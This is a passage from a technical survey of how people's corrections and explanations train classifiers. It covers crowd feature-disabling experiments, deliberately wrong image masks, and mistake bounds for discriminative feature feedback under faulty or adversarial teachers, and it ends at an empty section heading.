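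The workers could tell good features from bad ones. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features they rated highest lowered the average F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, and switching off the ten they rated lowest raised it to 0.743. On a task with four product categories, even switching off the lowest-rated features lowered F1 slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821.

The researchers then tested the corrected classifiers on texts from the original source and on texts from elsewhere.

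| Training texts | Test texts | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism | Posts from the same newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism | Web pages on the same subjects | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Reviews of clothing | Reviews of clothing | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Reviews of clothing | Reviews of music | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The same corrections made the classifier less accurate on posts from the newsgroups it was trained on, but more accurate on web pages. The model had learned to treat the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider, as signs of atheism. These names help classify posts from the same newsgroups, so removing them lowers accuracy there, but they don't help classify web pages.

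Sensible judgements also backfired in one case. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in a detector of abusive posts, and told workers not to treat words about gender as a sign of either category. They measured bias as the gap between the model's error rates on texts about men and about women and its overall rate. After the corrections, the gap for harmless posts wrongly flagged as abusive grew from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features combined abuse with gender, as in the phrase "these girls are terrible". A worker would reasonably call such phrases abusive and keep the feature, and the retrained model may have relied on it more.

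One annotator then switched off every feature that prominently involved a gendered word, even if it also detected abuse. This reduced the gap to 0.205, but it disabled 18 of the 30 features and lowered F1 from 0.783 to 0.743. With biographies of surgeons and nurses, the crowd's original answers had already reduced the corresponding gap from 0.250 to 0.163, while lowering F1 by 1.6 points.

### Why the results differ

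Only some of the plausible explanations have direct evidence. The amount of training data has the best support, because Wu and colleagues varied it and found that gains turned into losses as it grew. EluciDebug fits this pattern, since it started with ten messages. But Wu and colleagues simulated their users, and none of the three experiments with people varied the amount of data.

The measured benefit of users' choices also depends on whether the model has a fault that the test can reveal. The film reviews in the practitioners' experiment contained no known shortcut, and the test reviews came from the same collection, so removing a word that predicted well could only be scored as a mistake. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested the same corrected models on familiar and unfamiliar texts and found a gain only on the unfamiliar ones. The gain was much larger for the newsgroups, which had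 obvious shortcuts, than for clothing reviews, but two tasks are too few to establish a rule.

An older experiment, described in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), supports this explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers explanations of ten predictions and removed the words that the workers rejected. They repeated this three times, and the classifier generalised better after each round. The workers saw only a few examples at a time, so corrections based on a narrow view can still help when the data are full of shortcuts. Repeating the film-review experiment with a planted shortcut and a test set without it would be informative.

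Feedback on the effect of each change doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The practitioners and the EluciDebug users got this feedback, while FIND's workers got none and still improved the classifier on unfamiliar texts. The kind of feedback could matter, since a list of flipped predictions gives a user more information than a change in one noisy score, but nobody compared the two.

It is also a conjecture that people would behave differently if they were training a classifier for their own use. Kulesza and colleagues had in mind an engineer sorting e-mail into her own folders, but their experiment used the same fixed newsgroup labels for everyone. Wu and colleagues wonder whether people would pay more attention to performance if the classifier were their own.

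Adding evidence may also help more than removing it, but this too is untested. The practitioners could only remove words from a model that already had thousands, while EluciDebug's users mostly added words to a model that had ten.

These classifiers are small by current standards. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies in which people corrected text models through explanations, and only two of them used pre-trained language models such as BERT. FIND is especially hard to scale, because the standard version of BERT has 768 features, while these networks had 30. With ten workers per feature, BERT would need 7,680 judgements instead of 300. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off larger components of the network instead.

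In *LIMEADE* (2020), users give advice on the words or other understandable features in an explanation, rather than on the model's internal features. The system generates artificial examples that express this advice and retrains the opaque model on them. The number of judgements therefore no longer depends on the size of the network, but users would still be deciding from one explanation at a time, and would be just as tempted to strike out the word "problems".

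## Wrong corrections fed to image classifiers on purpose

When people correct a real classifier, good and bad corrections are mixed together, so it is hard to tell how much harm a mistake does. To measure that harm, an experimenter has to know where the shortcut is and give the model wrong masks on purpose. Researchers have done this mostly with image classifiers, because they can add the shortcut to the images.

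### Two cues and a strong penalty

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into two equally common categories and can follow either of two cues. The genuine cue, such as the shape of the animal, is right 90% of the time in both training and use. The shortcut, such as the background, is always right in the training photographs, so training favours it, but it is right only half the time in use. Every training photograph is then given the same kind of mask, with a penalty strong enough to make the classifier abandon any cue the mask covers.

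| Mask | Cue the classifier follows | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | shortcut | 100% | 50% |
| On the shortcut | genuine cue | 90% | 90% |
| On the genuine cue | shortcut | 100% | 50% |
| On an empty part of the picture | shortcut | 100% | 50% |
| On both cues | neither | 50% | 50% |

A mask on an empty part of the image penalizes nothing that the classifier uses. A mask on the genuine cue also seems harmless here, but only because the classifier was already ignoring that cue. If the photographs contained no shortcut, the same mask would cut accuracy from 90% to 50%. The one useful mask, on the shortcut, lowers training accuracy, so a developer who watched only training accuracy would reject it.

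Real annotators would produce a mixture. Say 60% of the masks cover the shortcut, 10% cover the genuine cue by mistake, and the rest cover nothing that matters. Let $c$ be the cost of relying on a masked cue in one photograph, counted in training errors. The average cost per photograph is then

$$\text{shortcut: }0.6c\qquad\text{genuine cue: }0.1+0.1c\qquad\text{guessing: }0.5$$

and training picks the cheapest. With $c=0.1$ the costs are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.5, so the classifier keeps the shortcut. With $c=1$ they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, and it moves to the genuine cue. With $c=10$ they are 6, 1.1 and 0.5, and it gives up both cues and guesses. The masks are the same each time, but they help only if $c$ lies between 0.2 and 4.

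Without the mistaken 10%, any $c$ above about 0.17 would work. With 40% of the masks on the genuine cue, $c$ would have to lie between 0.5 and 1. Mistakes therefore narrow the range of safe penalties. A real network can rely partly on each cue, so its accuracy would change more gradually than in this example.

### Six methods and four kinds of mask

The main experiment is by Friedrich and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. They compared six ways of using a mask:

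| Method | What it does with the mask |
|---|---|
| RRR | penalizes sensitivity to the marked pixels (the penalty of Ross and colleagues) |
| RRR-G | penalizes the marked area for lighting up in a GradCAM heat map |
| RBR | adds to the penalty an estimate of how changing the training image would change the model |
| CDEP | separates the marked area's contribution to the output from the rest, and penalizes it |
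| HINT | rewards GradCAM maps that match a mask of the right region |
| CE | adds copies of the image with random values in the marked pixels, as CAIPI does |

They used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a square in one corner that hints at the label, and a version with small pictures of clothing instead of digits. Each has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and the squares measure 4×4 pixels. They also used the photographs of skin lesions, but only with correct masks, because they suspected that these photographs contained other, unknown shortcuts.

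A program drew four kinds of mask. A correct mask covered the square exactly or, for HINT, the digit or garment. An incomplete mask covered half of that area. An arbitrary mask was a 5×3 rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, placed to touch neither the square nor the digit. An empty mask marked nothing. Every training image in a trial had the same kind of mask.

On the digits, the uncorrected network classified 78.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.8% for a network trained without the squares. This table shows the change from 78.9%, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five runs.

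| Digits | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 ± 1.2 | +19.6 ± 1.4 | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 ± 2.8 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 ± 1.8 | +9.5 ± 7.0 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 ± 3.0 |
| RBR | +20.2 ± 1.2 | +17.2 ± 1.8 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 ± 1.9 |
| CDEP | +18.2 ± 1.8 | +17.9 ± 1.4 | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 ± 4.5 |
| HINT | +17.7 ± 1.5 | +17.7 ± 1.6 | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 ± 6.3 |
| CE | +20.0 ± 1.3 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |

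On the clothing, the uncorrected network scored 58.3%, against 89.1% without the squares.

| Clothing | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +31.1 ± 2.9 | +24.2 ± 4.0 | +1.4 ± 4.4 | +1.3 ± 3.9 |
| RRR-G | +20.3 ± 4.2 | +12.4 ± 5.1 | +7.9 ± 4.4 | +0.5 ± 4.0 |
| RBR | +29.3 ± 3.3 | +16.0 ± 4.0 | −37.3 ± 24.5 | +1.4 ± 3.9 |
| CDEP | +18.4 ± 2.6 | +16.8 ± 7.2 | +12.2 ± 4.8 | +6.0 ± 8.7 |
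| HINT | −0.1 ± 4.8 | +21.0 ± 4.4 | −3.2 ± 18.2 | −2.3 ± 4.7 |
| CE | +29.4 ± 3.3 | +3.4 ± 3.9 | −1.2 ± 3.9 | −0.4 ± 3.1 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks are nearly as good as correct ones for all methods. Their results support this for RRR, CDEP and HINT on the digits, but not in general. With half-masks, RRR-G lost about half of its gain on the digits, RBR lost almost half of its gain on the clothing, and CE lost most of its gain on both. They explain that CE lost its gain because the original images stay in the training set with the whole square, and the copies still contain half of it. Half a square is enough to identify the category, since it has the same shade as the whole.

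On the clothing images, HINT gained nothing from correct masks but 21 points from half-masks. It isn't clear why half a mask would help more than a whole one. Training with HINT tended to crash unless the researchers set its weight carefully, so unstable training may explain the result.

An arbitrary mask should change nothing, because it is equivalent to the mask on an empty part of the picture in the two-cue example. The changes for RRR and CE were well within the noise, but RBR got much worse. Its very large spread on the digits suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. If two of the five runs had fallen to 10%, the level of guessing, and the other three had gained nine points, the average and spread would be about what the researchers report. They also suspect that training collapsed. The rectangle covered nothing the network needed, so the damage probably came from RBR itself.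 The researchers had to cap its penalty during training because it could grow out of control.

CDEP improved by 17.8 points on the digits when the masks were meaningless, almost exactly as much as with correct masks. Friedrich and colleagues say that this casts doubt on the method, since the content of the feedback seems not to matter. In other experiments too, without a control group of models that gets meaningless corrections, a model's improvement after people correct it doesn't prove that their corrections were right. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses a related control, a comparison model that receives the same masks but uses them only to alter the training images.

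These trials didn't test the most worrying mistake, which is penalizing a network for using the digit or the garment itself. They therefore can't show how much accuracy a network loses when people mark sound evidence as irrelevant. The trials also didn't mix good masks with bad ones, as a group of real annotators would. The mixture matters because a few masks can have a large effect. In a separate trial with correct masks, RRR needed only a few dozen to overcome the squares.

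The researchers set each method's weight by trying values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and keeping the one with the best test accuracy. They could do this because the test images lacked the shortcut. A developer without such images would probably choose worse weights, and the two-cue example suggests that a bad weight does more harm when some masks are wrong.

### Measuring reliance on the wrong region

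Test accuracy shows whether the shortcut still does damage, but only if the test images lack it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the marked region lights up in the model's explanations:

$$\text{WR}=\frac{\text{marked pixels that the explanation lights up}}{\text{all marked pixels}}$$

WR ("wrong reason") is the percentage of a square's pixels that are lit. A pixel counts as lit if its value is above a threshold, such as the average over all the test explanations. If 4 of a square's 16 pixels are lit, WR is 25%.

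With correct masks on the digits, RRR reduced WR from 23.1% to 0.0% on maps of the network's sensitivity to each pixel, which is what RRR's penalty acts on. WR fell only from 38.7% to 13.3% on GradCAM maps and from 59.8% to 32.1% on LIME explanations. The network had learned to keep the square out of the sensitivity maps more thoroughly than out of the others. HINT raised test accuracy to 96.6%, but WR on its GradCAM maps rose from 38.7% to 46.8%, so a developer who saw only the heat maps would have judged that correction a failure.

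On the skin photographs, no method improved accuracy on images without the coloured patches, and RBR lowered it from 88.4% to 80.3%. The uncorrected network scored higher (93.0%) on a test set that included harmless lesions with patches, which is consistent with it using the patches as a sign that a lesion is benign. With RRR, the network scored 94.2% on that set, so it may still have been using the patches. WR alone wouldn't have shown this, because RRR lowered WR on all three kinds of map.

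### Telling a model what to ignore or what to use

Five of the six methods use a mask of the region the model should ignore, while HINT uses a mask of the region it should focus on, so the same annotator mistake affects them differently.

| Slip by the annotator | Mask of what to ignore | Mask of what to use |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves something out | a shortcut survives | the model loses sound evidence |
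| Marks too much | the model loses sound evidence | a shortcut survives |

If an annotator misses the snow in one corner of a picture, an "ignore" mask lets the model keep using that snow. If she outlines a wolf but misses its tail, a "use" mask trains the model to treat the tail as irrelevant. HINT compares the heat map with the mask over the whole image, so it lowers the heat everywhere outside the outline. Hasty annotators are more likely to leave things out than to add them, so "ignore" masks are safer when losing evidence is worse than keeping a shortcut.

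Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two types of feedback on clothing pictures with bright squares in the corners. In one version the corner was random, and in the other each clothing category had its own corner. They trained one network for each combination of version and feedback type, and all the masks were accurate. Overlap is the Dice score between the heat map and the garment.

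| Squares | Feedback | Overlap with garment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corner | none | 0.27 | 87.65% |
| Random corner | use the garment | 0.44 | 85.20% |
| Random corner | ignore the square | 0.65 | 85.53% |
| Corner fixed by category | none | 0.21 | 88.00% |
| Corner fixed by category | use the garment | 0.44 | 84.50% |
| Corner fixed by category | ignore the square | 0.70 | 86.21% |

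Both kinds of feedback improved the heat maps but slightly reduced accuracy. Hagos and colleagues recommend "ignore" masks and argue that the better explanations outweigh the lost accuracy. The "ignore" masks clearly did better on overlap, but the accuracy results are not very informative. The squares hardly harmed the uncorrected networks, which scored almost as well as Friedrich and colleagues' network did on clothing without squares, so corrections could recover little accuracy. The test images also contained squares. With only one network per condition, the accuracy difference of a third of a point between the two kinds of feedback could easily be chance.

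It's also strange that a network trained to use the garment focused on it less than a network trained to ignore the square. The loss that Hagos and colleagues print penalizes heat inside the mask, which suits a mask of what to ignore, and they don't explain how they adapted it to a mask of what to use. The gap may come from that adaptation as much as from the type of feedback.

On the skin photographs, Friedrich and colleagues found that HINT's heat maps highlighted the lesion more reliably than those of the penalty methods. They recommend asking people for both kinds of mask. This would take more of the annotators' time, but an error in one mask would often contradict the other, so a developer could send the picture back for another look.

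### Accurate outlines that include the clothes

In their study of men and women, Satriani and colleagues used outlines from MS COCO, a public collection of photographs, in place of feedback from users. The first author chose the photographs and labelled each person as male or female by hand. The outlines were precise, but they included clothing, which the researchers name as a source of stereotyped guesses. A network could therefore stop using the kitchen in the background and still rely on a skirt.

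The corrections lowered the background's share of the total heat from 74% to 58% in the setting with the best overlap, which used CAIPI's copies, and to 49% in the setting with the lowest share, which mixed CAIPI and the penalty. Overlap depended heavily on which pictures were corrected. With five copies per picture, corrections to pictures that the network had classified correctly and confidently gave the best overlap of all, while corrections to pictures with uncertain predictions lowered the Dice score from 0.316 to 0.229. This conflicts with the usual practice in active learning, which is to pick uncertain cases.

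Satriani and colleagues also report that most settings reduced gender bias. Their measure is the share of all errors that fell on women, 53.8% for the uncorrected network and 52.0% in the setting with the best overlap. The share came closer to half in 16 of the 22 settings. But a share of the errors can become more equal while everybody is worse off. If the test set, like the whole dataset, was half men and half women, these are the error rates:

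| | Photographs of men misclassified | Photographs of women misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 23.5% | 27.4% |
| Setting with the best overlap | 32.5% | 35.3% |

The gap shrank from 3.9 to 2.7 points because the network's performance fell more for men than for women, so few people would call the classifier fairer.

The changes also involve very few photographs. The paper gives a test set of 257 photographs, but the accuracies of the uncorrected network and all six CAIPI settings correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 118, not 257. The three parts of the dataset that the paper lists also add up to 118 fewer than the total. If the researchers computed the accuracies on 118 photographs, the one CAIPI setting that improved accuracy (from 74.6% to 75.4%) got one more photograph right, and the setting with the best overlap, which lost more than eight points, got ten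 fewer right. With either test set, the shift in the women's share of errors amounts to one or two photographs.

### Training that tolerates rough masks

People's masks are rarely as neat as these outlines. In *RES*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) designed a loss for hand-drawn masks. They point out that the borders of such masks are inexact and that people stop marking once they have marked enough to justify the answer. In their example, an annotator explains why a photograph shows wild nature by circling some wildflowers, but misses one. A method that treats everything outside the mask as irrelevant would then penalize the model for using the missed flower.

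An annotator can mark areas to use and areas to ignore. Let $H$ be 1 where she marked "use", −1 where she marked "ignore" and 0 where she marked nothing. The loss for one image is

$$\max\{0,\ \lVert(\hat M-H)\cdot\mathbf 1_{H\neq 0}\rVert-\alpha\}\;+\;d\big(M\cdot\mathbf 1_{H\neq 0},\ h\cdot\mathbf 1_{H\neq 0}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model's heat map, and $\hat M$ is the same map with hot pixels set to 1 and cold ones to −1. The term $\mathbf 1_{H\neq 0}$ is 1 on marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, so unmarked pixels add nothing to this half of the loss, and the model may use the missed flower if it helps. The margin $\alpha$ allows small disagreements without penalty. In the other half, $d$ is a distance and $h$ is a copy of the annotator's marks, blurred so that a border drawn a little too wide or too narrow matters less.

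Gao and colleagues tested this method on two tasks, telling men from women and telling nature from city scenes. Each task had 1,600 photographs with human-drawn masks, but only 100 of the photographs were used for training. They compared the method with GRADIA and HAICS, which both treat the masks as correct. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area, as for the chest X-rays, and all figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

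| Training | Men or women, accuracy | Men or women, overlap | Nature or city, accuracy | Nature or city, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68.4 | 13.7 | 93.4 | 38.6 |
| GRADIA | 70.0 | 16.7 | 95.0 | 39.6 |
| HAICS | 69.3 | 17.6 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| RES, fixed blur | 71.3 | 23.0 | 95.9 | 46.0 |
| RES, learned blur | 70.4 | 23.6 | 95.5 | 44.6 |

Masks drawn by ordinary people helped even the methods that treated them as exact. The loss that tolerates mask errors added about one more point of accuracy and a larger gain in overlap. *CAMAL* (2026), which uses outlines of objects to steer a model's attention, similarly reports modest gains in accuracy and clearer improvements in where the model attends.

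With only 10 or 20 training photographs, GRADIA and HAICS did worse than training on labels alone, while RES still improved accuracy by 2% to 5%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the other two methods learned the annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test with cleaner masks, and a network trained on ten pictures might overfit to perfect masks too. Their results hardly changed with $\alpha$ over the range they tried, so the margin of tolerance may matter less than the blur or the exemption for unmarked pixels.

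RES tolerates imprecise borders and omissions, but its loss cannot distinguish a mistaken judgement from a sound one, so if a person confidently marks the wolf as something to ignore, the model is trained to ignore it. *MAGI*, which *DUE* (2024) describes as a generative model for several noisy and incomplete annotations, could in principle use disagreement between annotators to catch some of these errors. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) makes the criticism that people have seldom tried such methods in their own work, and builds RES into a tool in which users adjust the borders of an explanation.

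Another approach changes the penalty so that it needs fewer masks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) limits how sensitive the model can become to the marked pixels under small changes to the image, whereas RRR penalizes only the sensitivity at the image itself. With fewer masks, RRR struggled, and the new method kept accuracy much higher on the worst-served group of images. A few dozen masks were enough for RRR in Friedrich and colleagues' trial, but the two experiments measured different things, since average accuracy can recover while accuracy on one group of images stays low.

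Improving the masks may help more than making training tolerate bad ones. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) guides a classifier with heat maps, which are often noisy. With more reliable guide maps, the classifier's accuracy on two unfamiliar photograph collections rose from 39.0% to 45.4% and from 46.6% to 56.8%. Those gains are several times what RES added over the methods that took masks literally, although the tasks and networks differ. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that automatic masks from a general-purpose outlining program worked better than training without masks, and that masks the system learned for the task worked better still. But a system that draws its own masks from the training photographs cannot identify snow as a shortcut if every wolf in them stands in snow.

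## Mathematical limits on the harm from wrong or hostile explanations

Experiments with wrong masks measure the damage only from the mistakes they test. A proof can cover every mistake a person could make, including those chosen to do the most harm, but only if the learning problem is simple enough to analyse. One such problem is discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*.

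In this set-up, the program explains a prediction by pointing to an earlier example instead of highlighting part of the input. Shown a seahorse, it might answer "mammal, because it is similar to a horse". The teacher then gives the right label, fish, and names a feature that distinguishes the two animals, such as "lives in water". A feature is any property that is true or false of an example. If the program's label is right, the teacher gives no feedback.

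### A run with a faithful teacher

The program keeps a list of rules. Each rule belongs to an earlier example, carries that example's label, and has conditions that a new example must meet. If no rule fits, the program falls back on the label of the first example it received. When a rule causes a mistake, the program adds the opposite of the teacher's feature to that rule as another condition. When the fallback causes a mistake, the program creates a rule for the new example, with the teacher's feature as its only condition.

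Here is a small run, in which the program checks older rules first.

| Animal | Program's answer | Teacher's correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | none (first example) | amphibian | fallback: amphibian |
| Horse | amphibian, like the frog | mammal, "warm-blooded" | new: warm-blooded → mammal |
| Hawk | mammal, like the horse | bird, "has feathers" | horse rule becomes: warm-blooded, no feathers → mammal |
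| Owl | amphibian, like the frog | bird, "has feathers" | new: has feathers → bird |
| Trout | amphibian, like the frog | fish, "has fins" | new: has fins → fish |

After four mistakes, the program gives the right label to every land mammal, bird, fish and amphibian.

To prove a limit on mistakes, Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the examples fall into $m$ groups, which the program doesn't know. Later papers call this the component model. All the examples in a group have the same label, although several groups may share a label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature is true throughout one group and false throughout the other, and a faithful teacher always names such a feature. "Lives in water" therefore only has to separate the group containing seahorses from the group containing horses, not all fish from all mammals.

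Under these assumptions, the program makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, however many examples it sees. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, either in a new rule or in an old one, so there can be no more mistakes than conditions. A rule always fits every member of its own group, so no group ever gets two rules, and there are at most $m$ rules. A rule starts with one condition and gains at most one more for each of the other $m-1$ groups, because once a feature has excluded a group, no member of that group reaches the rule again. The list therefore has at most $m$ rules with at most $m$ conditions each, or $m^2$ conditions in total.

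With four groups the limit is 16, and the run above made four mistakes. The limit doesn't depend on the number of available features, which can even be infinite. It is fairly tight for this program, since some sequences of examples force at least $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ mistakes. With 100 groups, the worst case is between 4,851 and 10,000 mistakes. If the teacher reuses features, so that she uses only $f$ different ones, the program makes at most $fm$ mistakes. With ten features and 100 groups, that lowers the limit from 10,000 to 1,000.

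Dasgupta and colleagues also ran the program on a dataset of 101 animals with seven labels and 21 true-or-false features. In the run they report, it made 14 mistakes before settling on a final list of rules. A simulated teacher picked at random among the features that distinguished the two animals being compared. Those features didn't necessarily separate whole groups, and the researchers suggest that a person would choose more carefully.

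A peer reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the program was too passive, because its rules come from the teacher and it needs her to respond to every prediction. The reviewer accepted that naming a feature is not much harder than giving a label. But responding to every prediction adds to the teacher's work, because the limit applies only to the program's mistakes and she must check its correct predictions too.

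### One false feature

Suppose the teacher makes one mistake in the run above. When the program calls the hawk a mammal because it is like the horse, she says that the hawk is a bird because it is "smaller than a person". This feature is true of the hawk and false of the horse, so the program can't detect the error by checking the two animals. But the feature doesn't separate birds from land mammals. The horse rule is now "warm-blooded, not smaller than a person → mammal".

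The owl and the trout cause the same mistakes as before. The next animal, a fox, is too small for the horse rule, so the program falls back on "amphibian". The teacher corrects this with "mammal, warm-blooded", and the program adds another mammal rule at the end of its list. An ostrich follows, and the horse rule labels it a mammal because it is larger than a person. The teacher says "bird, has feathers", and the program adds the condition that the horse rule should have had from the start.

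From then on every label is right, so the slip caused two extra mistakes. However, the horse rule still includes the irrelevant condition about size, which the teacher will never correct because she responds only to wrong labels.

A wrong label can do more damage. Suppose the program correctly calls a toad an amphibian, but the teacher mistakenly says it is a reptile because it has dry skin. The program creates a rule that labels animals with dry skin as reptiles and cites this toad as its reason. It then calls the next toad a reptile. The teacher now has to name a difference between the two toads, and can only offer something like "has a spot on its back". The rule then excludes toads with spots, but the program makes the same mistake on the next plain toad. As long as the teacher can find new differences, the 2018 program may repeat this mistake without limit.

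### A limited number of departures

*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) lets the teacher depart from the faithful behaviour on at most $k$ examples. On those examples she may give any label or feature, and an adversary may choose when they appear. These exceptions are meant to cover both errors and animals, such as the platypus, that do not fit simple rules.

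Dasgupta and Sabato show that treating each departure as its own group and keeping the old program fails. If an unusual animal sits in the middle of a large group, the rest of the group has to split into pieces, each of which differs from that animal in a single feature. In their example, one exception turns a single group into at least $d+1$ groups, where $d$ is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the guarantee of at most $m^2$ mistakes for $m$ groups rises to about a million. They also prove that any program must make a number of mistakes proportional to $m^2$ in the worst case, so a better program cannot avoid this by improving on $m^2$.

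Their own program waits for repeated evidence. It adds a condition to a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature against the same earlier example $s+1$ times, where $s$ is the largest number of departures that could repeat one feature in this way. It also deletes rules that become too long or attract too many different features. The number of mistakes is at most

$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

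The program creates at most $m+k$ rules, one for each group and one for each departure. The bracket on the right limits the number of mistakes each rule can cause, including the one that led to its creation. If careless errors rarely name the same false feature, $s$ is small, but a hostile teacher can repeat one false feature every time, which makes $s$ equal to $k$. The program also waits for correct features to be repeated, which delays useful corrections. With $s=1$, it would have to receive "has feathers" twice before changing the horse rule.

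Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that a much simpler program does better. The program accepts every correction immediately and deletes any rule that reaches $m$ conditions. New rules start with no conditions, so each condition in a rule corresponds to one mistake it caused. A sound rule has at most $m-1$ conditions, one for each other group, so a rule with $m$ conditions must have come from a departure or gained a condition from one. In the animal example, the mislabelled toad's rule could cause four further mistakes before the program deleted it.

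The resulting limit is

$$m(m-1)+mk$$

The program creates at most $m+k$ rules, each of which can cause $m-1$ mistakes without being deleted. It deletes at most $k$ of them, after one more mistake each, which gives $(m+k)(m-1)+k$, the same number. This sum doesn't include the mistake that leads the program to create each rule. The omission is harmless for sound rules, because the group of the first example never needs a rule, but it seems to matter for bad ones, so it may be safer to allow $m+1$ mistakes per departure instead of $m$. The total grows linearly with $k$ either way.

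Sabato also gives a version for problems where every group has its own label. When a good example fails to fit its rule, the program can tell from the label which rule is at fault and remove one bad condition instead of deleting the whole rule. It also creates new rules only with a small probability, so a departure seldom produces one. The expected number of mistakes is at most $2m(m-1)+6k$.

The table puts ten groups into these formulas.

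| Departures | Dasgupta and Sabato, no feature repeated ($s=1$) | Dasgupta and Sabato, always the same feature ($s=k$) | Sabato | Sabato, one group per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 231 | 100 | 186 |
| 10 | 600 | 2,220 | 190 | 240 |
| 100 | 13,200 | 111,210 | 1,090 | 780 |

A hostile teacher who departs 100 times can therefore cause about 1,000 extra mistakes under Sabato's general limit, compared with more than 100,000 under the older one. The version for unique labels has a weaker guarantee when the teacher is nearly faithful, so it is worth using only with at least 23 departures. These are upper limits, and the damage in a typical run may be much smaller, as it was with the hawk.

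### Departures that come at random

The limits above are for a setting where an adversary decides when the departures happen. In a second setting, the examples arrive at random, and each has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being a departure. The teacher may still answer as badly as she likes on the departures.

With a fixed rate of departures, $k$ grows with the number of examples $n$. Dividing Sabato's general limit by $n$ gives a mistake rate of at most

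$$\frac{m(m-1)}{n}+\varepsilon m$$

With ten groups, 10,000 examples and departures on 1% of them, the guarantee is 10.9%, and more examples can't bring it below 10%. Dasgupta and Sabato's guarantee for this setting could grow to about $m^2$ times the departure rate, which is 100% here and so guarantees nothing.

Sabato proves that the mistake rate can fall to the departure rate, which here is 1%. Her method takes one example as a base, predicts that example's label for each example that follows, and records the feature the teacher names at the first mistake. It repeats this with new bases and keeps the features that come up often. Then it watches more examples, finds the list of rules that best fits them using only the kept features, and predicts with that list from then on. This leaves out false features that rarely come up, and leaving out a rare true feature adds few mistakes.

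The method needs on the order of $m^4/\alpha^3$ examples to come within $\alpha$ of the departure rate, ignoring constants, logarithms and a term for the desired certainty. For $m=10$ groups and $\alpha=1\%$, that is ten billion examples. The method also has to search a huge number of possible rule lists, and whether a fast program could do the same is an open question. The result is therefore mostly of theoretical interest.

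### Teachers of any kind

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the component model's assumption of a particular structure. The teacher can be any pair of functions, one that labels each example and one that names a feature for each pair of examples with different labels. The program knows a class of possible teachers but not which one it faces. The researchers define a number $d$ from a tree of all possible exchanges, and prove that $d$ is the smallest limit on mistakes that any deterministic program can guarantee when the teacher is faithful.

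Features can greatly reduce this number. Suppose each example is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and the label copies the digit in one unknown position. A program that learns only from labels can be wrong every time, because infinitely many positions always remain possible. If a teacher names the position after the first mistake, the program makes no more mistakes, so $d$ is 1.

If the teacher departs from her usual behaviour in up to $k$ rounds, a simple method limits the harm. The program runs the best method for a faithful teacher and starts afresh whenever that method has made $d+1$ mistakes. So many mistakes are impossible with a faithful teacher, so each restart proves that at least one departure has occurred, and there are at most $k$ restarts. The total is at most

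$$k(d+1)+d=(k+1)d+k$$

With $d=10$ and $k=5$, that is 65 mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues also construct classes of teachers for which any program, even one that makes random choices, makes at least $(k+1)d-k-2$ mistakes on average in the worst case, or 53 in this example. Their proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces. It takes $d$ pieces to work out the labelling rule, and $d-1$ pieces give no information about it. The teacher gives one piece with each correction, and only pieces given against the same earlier example can be combined. If that example has a false label, all its pieces are useless, and the program can't detect this until it has made $d$ mistakes.

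In learning from labels alone, the corresponding limit grows roughly as $k$ plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{kd}$, so when there are many wrong labels, each adds little more than one mistake. In the secret-sharing construction, a single false label can cause about $d$ mistakes, because it makes every explanation later given against that example useless. A false label can therefore cause more mistakes when the program also learns from explanations, although only for some classes of teachers. The proof doesn't test Teso and colleagues' expectation that errors in explanations matter more than errors in labels, because the damaging errors in the proof are false labels.

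Departures do less harm in the component model. With ten groups and ten departures, a program that restarted after each departure could make up to 1,000 mistakes, taking $d$ to be Sabato's faithful limit of 90. Her rule-deleting program can make at most 190, because it discards one bad rule and keeps the rest of what it has learned. No one has shown that 190 is the best possible limit, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem determine how many extra mistakes each departure can cause.

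### Answers that are right more often than not

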